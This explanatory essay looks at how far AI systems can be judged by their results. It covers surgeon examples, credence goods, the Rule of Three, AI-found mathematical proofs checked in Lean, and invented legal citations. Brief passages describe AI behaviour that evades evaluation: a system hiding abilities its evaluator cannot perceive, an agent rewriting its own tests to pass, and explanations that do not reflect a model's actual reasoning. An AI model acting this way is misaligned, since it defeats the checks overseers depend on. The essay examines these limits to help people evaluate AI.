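# Judging AI by its results without understanding how it works

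## The argument for judging AI by results

Outcome-based evaluation means judging a system by its results, without examining how it produces them. Most people judge artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula pastes it in and checks whether the totals are right. A shop owner who has an AI system build a booking page tries to make a booking. Ordinary users, who lack the training to inspect the system or, often, the work it delivers, have little else to go on.

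Specialists can see more of how a chatbot works, but less than one might expect. Today's chatbots run on neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as the words of a question, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The rules come from a training procedure, not a programmer. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network until the outputs improve. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* puts the number of these adjustable strengths at about 175 billion for GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. The mechanism that produces a result is spread across large parts of the network. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers say that research on these internals has produced real insights, but they doubt it will be practical on its own. Such a system is commonly called a "black box" because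 anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow its workings.

Some people hold that this opacity matters much less than it seems to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What users care about is the result: a correct answer, an app that runs, a disease that goes away.
2. Users can observe whether they got the result.
3. A system that keeps producing the result deserves trust, whether or not anyone understands its mechanism.
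4. Therefore users can decide whether to trust an AI system by looking at its results, and nobody needs to understand how it works.

### Who makes the argument

The technology writer Daniel Miessler makes this argument in *Judge AI by Outputs, not Mechanism* (2025). He starts with a 1950s soul version of "Many Men" by the rapper 50 Cent and argues that music that moves people is real music, wherever it came from. He then defines understanding by what it achieves, so an actor understands a task if it can interpret the task and the desired outcome well enough to create an acceptable result. Under his test, a non-human technology understands if it produces output that would have required understanding or intelligence from a human. Miessler adds that nobody can cut open a human brain and point to where the understanding is either, yet we still say that people understand.

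In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their answers. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator judges only the replies and never looks inside the machine.

The best-known version of the argument about trust, as opposed to intelligence, is a question that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted on Twitter on 20 February 2020. Blunt reproduces it in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. A cancer patient can choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of cases and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. Hinton asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" The question has force because a rule requiring an explanation would leave ten more of every hundred patients uncured.

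Hinton's defenders point out that nobody applies the demand for explanation consistently. *All Boxes Are Black* (aelkus, 2020) recounts the software executive Peter Wang's reply that medicine already consists of black boxes, since anyone who swallows a pill is trading a likelihood of cure against a likelihood of complications. In *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare*, Pande (2020), an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, observes that a doctor can list some of the data behind a diagnosis but cannot reconstruct everything in her training and experience that led to it. Chater and Myers extend the point to people in general. Psychologists have found that people routinely invent plausible reasons for their choices without meaning to mislead, because they have no conscious access to how they made them, yet we still trust one another.

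This is a strong case, and it refutes the idea that nobody may ever rely on what they cannot explain. However, Chater and Myers also describe what people do instead of explaining how someone's mind works. They ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and watch whether a person stays consistent over months and years. Trust between people therefore rests on a good deal of testing. It also rests on a shared cognitive architecture and range of bodily experience, which give people reasonable expectations of each other. People don't share these with an AI system, so they lack that basis for knowing what to expect from it.

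### Objections to the surgeon example

In the best replies to Hinton, people asked for more information about the AI surgeon's results rather than an explanation of how it works. The AI researcher Kate Crawford asked about the 10% of patients whom the AI fails to cure. If the developers had trained it mostly on data from white men, it might do consistently worse for women and for Black patients, and then the right choice of surgeon would depend on who the patient is.

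According to Blunt, the choice between the AI and the human surgeon depends on how their failures overlap. If the severity of the tumour decides every case, so that the AI fails on the worst 10% and the human on the worst 20%, everyone should choose the AI. But if the AI fails on unusual tumours and the human on small ones, a hospital could succeed in more than 90% of cases by assigning each patient to the better-suited surgeon.

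An average success rate can mislead an individual patient. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95% of typical patients, who make up four fifths of the total, and 70% of the rest. Its overall rate is the advertised 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, one patient in five is better off with the human, despite the human's lower average. Somebody could find this out by sorting the outcomes by type of patient, as Blunt recommends, without inspecting the AI's mechanism.

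In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("a misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates also objects that Hinton leaves out the option many patients would prefer, a human surgeon with AI support. He adds that a rational person would not decide on the basis of an average without knowing how it was calculated.

That last complaint matters most for ordinary users. Hinton's question includes the cure rates. In a real hospital, someone has to follow hundreds of patients, record who recovered and check that the two surgeons treated comparable cases. The patient sees one operation, and only after having chosen. "Users can observe the result" can therefore mean either that one person looks at one output or that people equipped to judge many outputs count the results systematically. Hinton's example is persuasive because it assumes the systematic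 count. In the everyday version of the argument, anyone can see whether the thing works, but this usually means one person looking at one output.

### Capability, reliability and safety

A good result can support the conclusion that a system can do a task, that it does the task reliably, or that it is safe to depend on. People easily slip from one of these conclusions to another.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Miessler's argument works because a single success is enough to establish capability, so one good song proves that the system can make a good song. But his essay doesn't discuss how often the system succeeds or what happens to someone who counts on it. Even a claim about capability requires care in identifying which ability a success shows. The Yale Review reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a programming test when the problems dated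 from before 2021, the end of its training data, and much worse on later ones. This strongly suggests that it had seen the older problems in training and that its success on them was partly recall.

Reliability is how often a system does the task correctly across the situations that matter. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at a similar one, so an accountant who can handle a complicated tax return can probably handle a simple one. AI systems have been much less consistent. In 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.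 Newer models may well handle these problems, but the finding shows why a correct answer to one wording of a question was poor evidence that a model would answer another wording correctly.

Whether it is safe to depend on a system depends on the stakes as well as its reliability. A system that fails once in a hundred uses would be excellent for recommending films but alarming for calculating drug doses. The risk depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone catches it first. For these reasons, a researcher interviewed by AIhub accepts black boxes where errors matter little, as in advertising or labelling pictures of dogs, or where a human can check and correct the output afterwards. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws a related distinction between "doxastic" trust, which concerns belief, and "pragmatic" trust, which concerns action, and discusses a paper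 on black-box algorithms in medicine. The paper argues that even a reliable algorithm should rarely be a physician's sufficient reason for a diagnosis or prescription, and that physicians must apply their own knowledge before acting on its output.

### What a buyer can see

Whether users can observe the result depends largely on what they asked for. Economists have studied the same problem in shopping for half a century. In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided product qualities into two kinds, a division he later restated in *Advertising as Information*. Buyers can judge a *search* quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before paying. They can judge an *experience* quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added *credence* qualities, which buyers cannot judge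 even after use, and their typical example is a repair service.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car repair. After the repair, the owner can see that the car runs again. But if the engine needed only an adjustment and the mechanic replaced the whole engine, the owner will notice no difference except a higher bill. The mechanic may also have made only the adjustment and charged for a new engine. Such things seem to happen a lot. The paper cites a survey for the Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

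AI output falls into all three classes. A picture for a birthday card is close to a search good, since the user can tell by looking whether they like it. A recipe is an experience good. Advice on whether a clause in a lease is enforceable is a credence good for most tenants, because it reads well, they follow it, nothing happens, and they never learn whether it was right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer write about sellers who cheat for money, as a garage might, but an AI system can give a bad answer without anybody intending to cheat. The effect is the same for a person who cannot see the fault. A *hidden failure* is a fault that leaves the visible result looking correct to the person judging it.

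The distinction also explains why people trust a good track record. According to Nelson, consumers' main control over experience goods is deciding whether to buy again. People stop buying bad tuna, so the brands that survive are probably edible. This is the best reason to trust a system that keeps satisfying its users. With a credence good, however, repeat buying rewards whatever *looks* satisfactory, and customers may go back for years to a mechanic who overcharges them.

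People can deal with this problem without learning to repair engines. For example, they ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list similar arrangements, including warranties, published standard times for common repairs, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies so that the person who prescribes a drug does not profit from its sale. Each arrangement either gives the customer something to check or removes a reason to cheat, and none requires the customer to understand the mechanism. Credence goods therefore show that the buyer's own impression is often not enough, but they don't prove that judging by results must fail.

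### What a clean record proves

If failures are easy to see and a user has relied on a system many times without one, the user can use statistics to work out fairly exactly how much that record proves.

Let *p* be the unknown chance that the system fails on any one use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent uses without failing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a long clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to ask how high *p* could be before the clean run becomes a 5% fluke, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The solution is

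*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as quite simple and very accurate when *n* is large.

After 20 uses without a failure, the bound is about 14%, so the user cannot rule out, at the usual standard of confidence, that the system fails one time in eight. After 300 such uses, the bound falls to about 1%. Lowering it to one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. Many people will never use one system that often for one kind of task, and even that bound is not very reassuring if each failure could injure someone. Surgeons face the same difficulty with operations that have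 not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised doctors to remember the rule whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

The bound depends on two conditions given in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook: the events must be independent, and their probability must be constant. Everyday use of AI can break both conditions.

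The most important way a clean record can mislead is that future uses differ from past ones. Suppose that one request in a hundred is hard, and that the system fails on half of the hard requests and none of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure. If it does, the user computes an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which is correct for that mixture of requests but doesn't apply to hard requests alone. Encouraged, the user starts bringing it only hard requests, and it fails on half of them. People tend to use new tools this way, trying them on small matters first and on larger ones once they trust them.

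A system's good record can also depend on something that was present only in the past cases. The Yale Review describes a neural network from a 2018 paper that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in images of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. Someone who photographs a mole at home will probably not put a ruler next to it. People found this fault by examining how the network reached its answers, which they could not have done from its score alone, although testing it on pictures without rulers could also have exposed the fault.

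Other breaches are more mundane, such as counting fifty versions of the same question as fifty independent trials. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an old model's record may not apply to its successor.

The rule also assumes that the user notices every failure. If the user notices only one in ten, 300 uses with no noticed failures put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of noticed failures, but the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. If the user never notices failures, a clean record of any length is compatible with any failure rate.

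### Differences an evaluator cannot perceive

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a theoretical paper, starts from that extreme case. It models an evaluator (a person or another AI system) by the differences the evaluator can perceive. The evaluator's perception sorts everything it might see into groups, and it cannot tell apart two things in the same group. Mahran compares this to a grid ruled over a surface, where the evaluator can see only which square something falls into.

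An evaluator cannot certify a difference it cannot perceive, because it bases its verdict on what it perceives. If two things look identical to it, it must reach the same verdict on both. Suppose one summary of a contract is accurate and another misstates who pays if the goods arrive late. A reader who cannot tell which is which, and who judges each by how it reads, will approve both or reject both, so the reader's approval gives no information about whether a summary contains the error.

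Put so briefly, this is close to a truism, and the paper is interesting for what Mahran derives from it. An evaluator can catch a system that perceives less than it does by testing the system on two cases that only the evaluator can tell apart, because the system must answer both in the same way. But a system that perceives more than the evaluator can behave exactly as though it didn't. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it lacks one unless the system cooperates. An evaluator that misses too much to judge the task also gets no warning, because its passes look the same as those of a competent evaluator.

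For the same reason, harder questions do not help if the person marking the answers still cannot tell good from bad. Another judge helps only if they can see a difference that all the existing judges miss. One commercial lawyer might see such a difference when a thousand more readers with the same blind spot would not.

The theory simplifies by treating perception as fixed and all or nothing, with no memory from one test to the next, whereas real users half-notice things, learn, and look things up. The misstated clause may also become visible when the goods arrive late. None of this helps the reader who has to decide today. But it does mean that the theory's conclusion is no objection to judging AI by its results where users can perceive the failures that matter to them, as they can in many uses of AI.

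### Five questions for any particular case

How much a good result proves therefore varies from one use to another. Five questions help to settle it.

1. *Does a failure show?* The person judging must be able to tell a bad result from a good one. A formula that returns an error message passes easily. An app made by vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it, may look the same whether or not it stores passwords safely.

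2. *Does it show in time?* Some failures become obvious only when nobody can repair them. A badly drafted will looks fine until its author has died.

3. *Did the system cause the result?* Many illnesses pass without treatment, and many businesses that adopt a new tool would have grown anyway. The standard remedy is a control group, meaning comparable people or cases that do not get the treatment or tool, so that one can see what would have happened without it. Comparable is the important word. Blunt points out that some surgical teams may improve their figures by picking the easier patients, and wants someone to check that the AI surgeon's 90% did not come about in the same way.

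4. *Has anyone seen enough varied cases?* The Rule of Three gives the minimum number for a clean record. The cases must also resemble the ones still to come, including the rare and difficult ones, and they should be numerous enough within each group of users to reveal whom the system fails.

5. *Could the system, or its training, have shaped the evidence?* A thermometer has no influence over the doctor who reads it. A chatbot writes the answer and often the explanation that persuades the user to accept it, and its developers may have trained it on what users approved of in the past. Chater and Myers warn that a model's justification can sound like a faithful account of its reasoning and bear no reliable relationship to the computation behind the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied the effect on users of an AI tool that extracts data from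 documents. They compared three aids for checking its answers: the full source text, retrieved passages, and explanations written by a language model. The explanations allowed people to check quickly, but they also led participants to trust the tool when they should not have, and made them less likely to detect its errors.

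## Proofs and answers that can be checked without being understood

Someone who could not find the factors of 8,051 can still confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051, whether the factors came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that people can check in much the same way. Outcome-based evaluation works best in these cases because a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass for a right one.

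### The Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, an old and well-known problem in algebraic geometry, is false. He had found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5, and he announced it in a very casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

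The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take some numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. You can work backwards from the output to the input with some maps, but not with squaring, because 2 and −2 both give 4. The graph of squaring flattens out at zero and turns back, so it reaches the same height twice. If a polynomial in one variable has the same non-zero slope everywhere, its graph is a straight line that never turns back, so you can always work backwards from the output to the input.

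A map with three inputs and three outputs has nine slopes at each point, one for each pairing of an input with an output. The Jacobian determinant combines these slopes into a single number. If that number isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near it, meaning that no two different inputs close enough to the point share an output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible as a whole.

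The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. In slightly simpler notation, it turns the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three outputs:

- first: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- second: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map refutes the conjecture if its determinant is a non-zero constant and yet two different inputs share an output. The shared output needs only fractions. Take *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2. Then *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the outputs are:

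- first: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = −1/4, nearly every term vanishes, and the outputs are again −1/4, 0 and 0. The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives the same outputs. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which of the three inputs they came from, so the map is not reversible.

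The determinant is −2 everywhere. Confirming this by hand is tedious, but algebra software does it in moments, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short code for it. A sceptic could also test the determinant at random points. It is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if it were not −2 everywhere, whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* drawn at random from 1 to 18,000 would give −2 with a probability of at most one in a thousand. The probability that three independent draws would all give −2 is at most one in a billion.

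By contrast, three faultless uses of a chatbot show only that its failure rate is probably below 63%, by the formula behind the Rule of Three. The lemma guarantees that a wrong polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point. Nobody has a comparable guarantee about a chatbot's errors, which may all occur on the kind of request that the user hasn't tried.

These checks show that the conjecture is false, and none of them depends on knowing how Claude arrived at the map. Explanations of the map came later and are still incomplete. Tao observes that more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. He then rebuilds it by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three inputs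 give the same output. But he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem.

Taking Claude's word would have been less reliable than checking the arithmetic. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), John D. Cook recounts asking Claude, soon after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the discovery. Anyone with the three inputs could show by hand that this was wrong.

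### How Lean checks a proof

Few proofs can be checked with a page of arithmetic. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians increasingly use Lean for such proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them.

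A Lean proof starts from a short list of axioms and draws conclusions using a fixed set of rules. One rule, for example, lets you conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against these rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The author can use any method to find the steps, including software that is often wrong, because the kernel checks only the final submission. Neither a persuasive style nor greater length helps a proof pass. In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days, working largely on its own. It has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, which would take a person about five months to read at one line a second without sleep.

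### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written, Lean-checked proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion products.

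Gaussian elimination lets a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exact statement in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. It concerns computing polynomials by additions and multiplications, where intermediate results can be reused. VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate size that can be computed this way in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. VNP includes all of VP, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. If the permanent lies outside VP, the two classes differ.

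Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3). Any fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2 raised to *k* log *n*. For every *k*, the exponent in this bound is larger than *k* log *n* once the table is large enough, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI obtained a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP before any mathematician had gone through it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this kind of certificate goes considerably beyond what journals normally demand. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and lists Claude as its only author, and that the Lean version runs to roughly 73,000 lines. OpenAI followed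 less than four hours later with 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

Experts, like ordinary users, often have to accept results like these before they understand the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove another famous statement, the Unique Games Conjecture, for as long as he had known her. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released a proof in October, she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. The proof came with a Lean certificate, so she could know that the conjecture was true well before she understood why.

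### What a layperson still relies on

A layperson who accepts VP ≠ VNP because Lean has checked a proof of it relies on the checker, the axioms and the translation of the claim into Lean. Somebody has to examine all three, though they can do so without following the proof.

Like any program, the checker can have bugs. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", the kind that could let a false proof through. The remedy is to run the proof through other checkers written by different people. This happened in November 2026, when Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's official kernel and several independent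 checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in every one of them.

An individual may not have a computer powerful enough to run the checker. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people reported compiling the code successfully. A layperson therefore relies on these people's reports, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

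The axioms are the easiest part to inspect. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. An author can add others, and a careless or dishonest author might add one that amounts to assuming the conclusion. But Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so an extra one is easy to spot.

Translation is the hardest to get right. As 新智元 points out, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. Buzzard illustrates the danger with a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They assert that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, but it still compiles as a statement.

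This mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the false version. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Both kinds are possible when stating VP ≠ VNP in Lean. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A Lean statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and no proof of it would compile. But suppose the Lean definition didn't allow a calculation to reuse its intermediate results. Such calculations are weaker, so the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of a less important theorem. Anyone who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would miss the mistake.

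To rule out such a slip, an expert reads the definitions and the statement, which may be a tiny part of the whole. The amount left to check varies a good deal. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. By contrast, Buzzard reports that the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, has a statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In mid-November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He wrote that the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. This is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against errors that would make it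 easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper doesn't cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who saw a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

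Readers must also work out what the theorem means in ordinary language. It doesn't mean that P versus NP is nearly settled, though readers could easily think so because VP ≠ VNP is often described as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains that the new theorem doesn't imply even the closest counterpart for ordinary computer circuits, which may be much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply.

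Some mathematicians object to the whole practice. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) protests that no human being can claim to understand Alpöge's proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The last complaint is weak, because the Lean and Mathlib communities published their checks, anyone can repeat them, and hardly any proof in a journal has had such scrutiny. However, the Association is right that a certificate doesn't supply understanding. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the checkers, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the proof to another problem needs to know how it works.

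### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program has a particular property. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use). Such proofs have historically taken experts years. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

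For some libraries, Claude had to patch bugs before it could complete the proof. A tester might try a million inputs and miss the one that causes a crash, but a proof that the program never crashes can't be completed until that bug is fixed.

The proof for one library, written for a type of processor called RISC-V, shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. It establishes that a single-threaded test program (one that does one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of ordinary use could support a claim about every such input. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, other programs, or other kinds of error, including wrong answers.

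A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the only written requirement is that the names in the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since no two names are out of order, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The customer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. People who build apps by vibe coding usually don't write down any properties to prove.

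### Is checking easier than producing?

These successes raise the more general hope that, if checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, people can supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves by checking the systems' work. The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known case for the premise in a 2025 post on the "asymmetry of verification". His examples include sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, and the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though a layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

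Computer science seems to support him. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is finding the prime factors of a large number. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that online encryption depends on these factors being hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, but nobody has proved it. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow informally puts the open question as whether we can efficiently compute everything we can efficiently verify.

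The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that checking is often no easier than producing. NP is poor evidence that checking is generally easier, because a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a one-line program that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In a milder case, a chatbot might report the permanent of a 50-row table as a single number, which nobody knows how to confirm quickly.

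Wentworth is right about the general claim, and Wei's post doesn't really depend on checking being generally easier than doing, since Wei gives examples of tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. A user needs to know whether their particular task is easy to check.

How hard a result is to check depends partly on what the producer supplies. Alpöge supplied a map as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which made his claim easy to check. If he had announced only that the conjecture was false, checking his claim would have meant solving the problem again. Similarly, a programmer who can't tell whether a complicated program will stop can ask for a proof that it does and check the proof with Lean. This works only if the producer can't alter the checker, since an AI agent that can rewrite its own tests may pass them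 without doing the task.

Many everyday requests have no such certificate, because nobody can write down exactly what would count as a correct answer. Others have answers that are easy to check in one respect and hard in another. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper on legal AI from within the New York court system, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A reader can catch a nonexistent case or a misquotation in a legal brief by checking the record, but has to redo the research to find out that the brief left out the decision that controls the outcome. A New York judge told the state's bar association that AI-generated filings often ignore controlling decisions from the appeals court.

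### Invented court cases

In 2023 lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, submitted a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers, and the case became the standard warning about AI in legal work.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) analyses *Mata* as a silent failure. The lawyer could not tell real cases from invented ones on review, because the invented citations looked valid. The paper also separates failures that no available check could detect from failures that a known check would have detected if somebody had used it. *Mata* clearly belongs to the second group. Lawyers have had searchable databases of court decisions for decades, and someone with no legal training could have looked up the six names in a few minutes. Reading the brief carefully would not have helped much, since a made-up case can have a plausible name, court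 and date.

The problem has grown since then. By 2026 the AI Hallucination database, maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, listed more than 2,293 such incidents, according to Williams. The failure rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. The database also includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Invented cases are probably over-represented among the AI errors that courts detect, because an opponent or a judge can prove that a case was invented by looking it up and finding nothing. Looking up the cited cases doesn't show whether the AI left out a relevant precedent.

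Courts have responded mostly by telling people to check their filings. A model rule that New York adopted in 2026 requires AI users to review their filings carefully and ensure that they contain no fabricated cases. A signature certifies that the review took place. Where a judge adopts the rule, it applies equally to people who represent themselves. Many of them have no other help, and Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get insufficient help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

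People without lawyers can at least find out whether a case the AI cites exists by searching for its name. Finding out whether the case supports their argument is much harder without training, because they have to read and understand a judge's opinion. To learn whether the AI missed a more important case, they would need to do the legal research they had asked it to do. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

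## Working apps built by people who cannot read the code

An app looks much easier to judge than a legal brief because its owner can use it. If she can log in and a test booking appears in the calendar, she has seen the result she asked for.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in a post on X in February 2025 for a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He pasted error messages back to the AI until they went away. He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects, but people soon used it for much more. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) write in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* that Lovable, a company whose service builds web apps from written descriptions, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native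 governance* that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, a hosting company that many of these apps use.

For many purposes, the owner of an app is the best judge of it. A hairdresser knows better than a programmer whether a booking page suits her salon. People who could not have built an app themselves now have substantial ones that work. Half of the 9,041 apps that Deng and colleagues collected had more than 8,254 lines of code, and half took less than nine days from the first change to the last.

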